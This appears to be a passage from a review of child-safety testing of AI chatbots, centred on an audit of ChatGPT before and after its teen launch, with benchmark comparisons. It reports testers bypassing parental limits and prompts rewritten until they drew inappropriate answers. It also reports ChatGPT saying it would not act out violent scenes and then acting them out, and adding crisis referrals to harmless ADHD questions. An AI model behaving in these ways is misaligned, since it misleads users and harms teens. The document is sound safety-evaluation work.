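A quick first pass of ten runs in each of the 576 cells guards against the worst guesses. It takes 5,760 runs, and a cell that leaks one time in five has about an 89 per cent chance of showing at least one leak. The first pass and the ranked test together take nearly 27,000 runs. Mock and colleagues ran 32,555 conversations, so that number is realistic for text that software can send and grade. Voice calls and group chats would be slower to test, because each needs suitable accounts and sometimes several participants.

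### The audit of ChatGPT before and after the teen launch

The published example closest to this design is the Youth AI Safety Institute's audit of ChatGPT, which tested the product before and after ChatGPT for Teens launched. The first round ran from 13 July to 17 August 2026, and the second from 25 August to 28 September. Testers sent more than 4,000 prompts, about half in each round.

The first round of testing, before the launch, used paid accounts. Some were registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, and others were registered to 17-year-olds and not linked. The second round added free accounts, accounts for other ages between 13 and 17, and accounts registered to 19-year-olds to test age prediction. Settings stayed on their defaults unless a test required otherwise.

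The mental health part had 390 different prompts, including the 201 that psychiatrists had marked in advance as warranting crisis help. Testers recorded what kind of help each reply offered, and at least three experts from a panel of four also judged the quality of the replies to each prompt. These are the results for the 201 prompts, from linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds:

| What the reply included | Before launch | After launch |
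|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Advice to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

The fall from 77 to 74 per cent could easily be due to chance. The changes in hotline mentions and trusted-adult advice are probably too large to be chance, although many prompts were similar, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

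An audit that published only the overall averages would also have missed changes in opposite directions. The share of replies with a hotline fell from 63 to 3 per cent on depression, from 64 to 32 per cent on psychosis, and from 88 to 77 per cent on suicide and self-harm, but it rose from 4 to 58 per cent on substance use.

ChatGPT also asked far fewer questions after the launch. The share of its replies to the 201 prompts that contained a question, often a check on whether the teenager was in immediate danger, fell from nearly all to 13 per cent. Across the matched mental health prompts, replies became about half as long but harder to read, with the reading level rising from roughly eighth grade to tenth grade.

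ChatGPT refused sexual roleplay throughout both rounds, and the reviewers judged many of its later crisis replies clinically sound. It also refused to give a 13-year-old a minimum calorie figure or help her hide signs of an eating disorder from her mother. It handled violent roleplay less well, sometimes saying that it would not act out a scene and then acting it out.

The Institute also sent 168 prompts about friendship, feelings and growing up. Most replies were practically the same before and after the launch, even though OpenAI had tightened its rules on implying that the model has feelings. Testers also got around some of the limits that parents had set.

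The audit also found that ChatGPT included a crisis resource in 27 of its replies to 30 prompts about ADHD, none of which warranted one. The Institute does not treat an unnecessary referral as a failure in itself, but a teenager who sees one in every answer may stop reading them. The audit did not report how often ChatGPT was too restrictive overall, so it cannot show whether the teen version refused more harmless questions than the adult one.

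The largest gap in the Institute's study is that it did not test image generation, voice or group chats, and it reports no results for agents. It therefore provides almost no evidence on whether a teenager's policy still applies when they switch features. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Institute did not calculate how often its graders agreed.

It also could not separate the effects of the new teen settings from the effects of OpenAI's changes to the underlying model. *GPT-5.6 August Update* describes GPT-5.5 Instant as the previous production model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, in the middle of the second round.

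Testing adult accounts too could have separated the effect of the teen settings from that of changes affecting everyone. Suppose the Institute had sent the same 201 prompts from adult accounts in both rounds, and hotline mentions had fallen from 33 to 25 per cent. Changes affecting everyone would then explain eight of the ten points, leaving two for the teen settings. If the adult figure had stayed at 33 per cent, the teen settings would be the likely cause of the whole drop.

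### Other tests of finished products

The Family Online Safety Institute (FOSI), a nonprofit that works with companies and governments, tested the earlier parental controls in November 2025. In *Testing OpenAI Parental Controls Parental Controls*, Zhu used a simulated teen account and found problems with age checks, slow enforcement, risky content and purchases made inside a chat. Malwarebytes quotes FOSI as concluding that the protections were "optional, easy to bypass, and inconsistent in blocking harmful content." Including purchases is valuable because most tests score only what an assistant writes.

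TechRepublic rightly noted that a test from before ChatGPT for Teens cannot show how the current product performs. Like Common Sense Media, FOSI has a tie to OpenAI, which is now a member, according to FOSI's *The Family Online Safety Institute Welcomes OpenAI as Newest Member*.

Before using a prompt on the child's account, Ersoz and colleagues rewrote it through OpenAI's API until it produced an inappropriate answer or 15 attempts had failed. This is a good way to find leaks, but the results can't show how often an ordinary teenager would encounter one, because the prompts were selected for their ability to get through.

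KORA's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* covers more products. A model playing a child held 1,144 conversations with 11 apps, and another model graded 47 per cent of the conversations as failures. Seven apps coached the simulated child on getting closer to a man in his twenties. The apps handled explicit dangers better than subtle ones such as manipulation, and their settings looked safer than their conversations were.

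KORA's testers used each app's default mode and set up a child's profile only if sign-up required it, so some failures may reflect adult settings. They also ran only four conversations for each of 26 risks in each app. Four conversations without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 53 per cent, so a good result on a single risk is weak evidence that the app handles it safely. A separate audit of 22 product features compared a minor's account with an adult's. That is close to the matched design, but the audit covered settings instead of replies.

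### Child-safety benchmarks

Most other child-safety tests send text to a model through its API. These tests are cheap to repeat and can compare dozens of models, but they bypass the account, the parental settings and often the company's filters.

The earlier benchmarks are broad. *MinorBench*, from Singapore's Government Technology Agency, has 299 prompts and grew out of a chatbot trial in a middle school. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested models separately for ages 7 to 12 and 13 to 17. *SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) covered ages 0 to 18 and tested 47 models. Models that scored higher for interactivity tended to score lower for age-appropriateness, so a company that makes its assistant more engaging may also make it less suitable for children.

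Several newer benchmarks include tests the full design would need. *CAREBench* (2026) tests how models respond to a vulnerable child and to someone who wants to harm a child. A test that used only teenagers' accounts would leave out the second case. The youth wellbeing benchmark apgard, built on KORA's tools, tested 18 models in their default state and with a child-aware prompt.

Arif and colleagues' benchmark also covers language and conversation length. Models scored significantly lower in Urdu than in English, Mandarin or Hindi, and in simulated conversations quality fell by as much as 0.959 points on a five-point scale. Running the full design in four languages instead of one would increase the number of cells from 576 to 2,304.

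Mock and colleagues provide the best evidence on teenagers. Twelve clinicians helped to build their benchmark, and its teen-aware prompt drew on OpenAI's Under-18 Principles. Across 18 chatbots, the prompt cut the failure rate from 43.3 to 24.9 per cent. The reduction was very uneven:

| Criterion | Failures without the prompt | Failures with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
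| Romantic and sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Help with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Responding to indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The prompt worked well where it named a behaviour to avoid, but did nothing for a duty that depends on noticing a hint. This may be partly because models often registered a warning sign without acting on it. When a chatbot's saved reasoning identified a risk but did not include a plan for everything the situation called for, 58 per cent of its replies failed, compared with 14 per cent when the plan was complete. The cases with complete plans may have been easier, so better planning would not necessarily close the whole gap.

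The headline failure rates are higher than the chance that any one conversation goes wrong, because a chatbot counted as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of the scenario. The researchers simulated all the teenagers and wrote the teen-aware prompt themselves, so the results don't measure ChatGPT for Teens.

### Teen results in system cards

OpenAI first published dedicated under-18 evaluations in its August 2026 card for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, covers six categories, including emotional reliance. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six and improved most on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and activities. OpenAI ran these tests with its under-18 protections in place.

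The scores are useful for comparing two models but not for estimating risk, because OpenAI chose difficult cases and warns against reading the results as real-world rates. They also count only unsafe answers, not refusals of harmless requests. The card measures those refusals for Astra, but not separately for teenagers, so a model could raise its under-18 scores by refusing to help with more biology homework without the card showing it.

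Here is what each test covers:

| Test | Ages | What it tested | Surfaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | 13–17, plus accounts aged 19 | ChatGPT | Text chat, parental controls |
| Zhu | Simulated teenager | ChatGPT | Chat, parental controls, purchases in chat |
| Ersoz and colleagues | Simulated child | ChatGPT | Text chat, parental alerts |
| KORA's app tests | 10–12 and 13–17 | 11 apps | Chat, product settings |
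| *MinorBench* | Children | Six models | Text |
| Jiao and colleagues | 7–12 and 13–17 | Several models | Text |
| Xing and colleagues | 0–18 | 47 models | Text |
| Arif and colleagues | 7–11 | 13 models | Text |
| *CAREBench* | Children, and people who might harm them | Leading models | Text |
| Mock and colleagues | 13–17 | 18 chatbots | Text |
| OpenAI's under-18 evaluations | Under 18 | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | Text |

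Common Sense Media and Ekō tested video in Sora, but neither sent the same requests to both Sora and ChatGPT, so their results cannot show which parts of a teenager's safety policy applied to text but not to video.

OpenAI could fill part of the gap with fairly little work by rerunning existing tests with the under-18 protections on. The Astra card reports tests of agents, chats connected to plugins, and requests that combine text with images, but it doesn't split any of the results by age. Rerunning the tests would require new scoring rules for teenagers, but the prompts and the software already exist.
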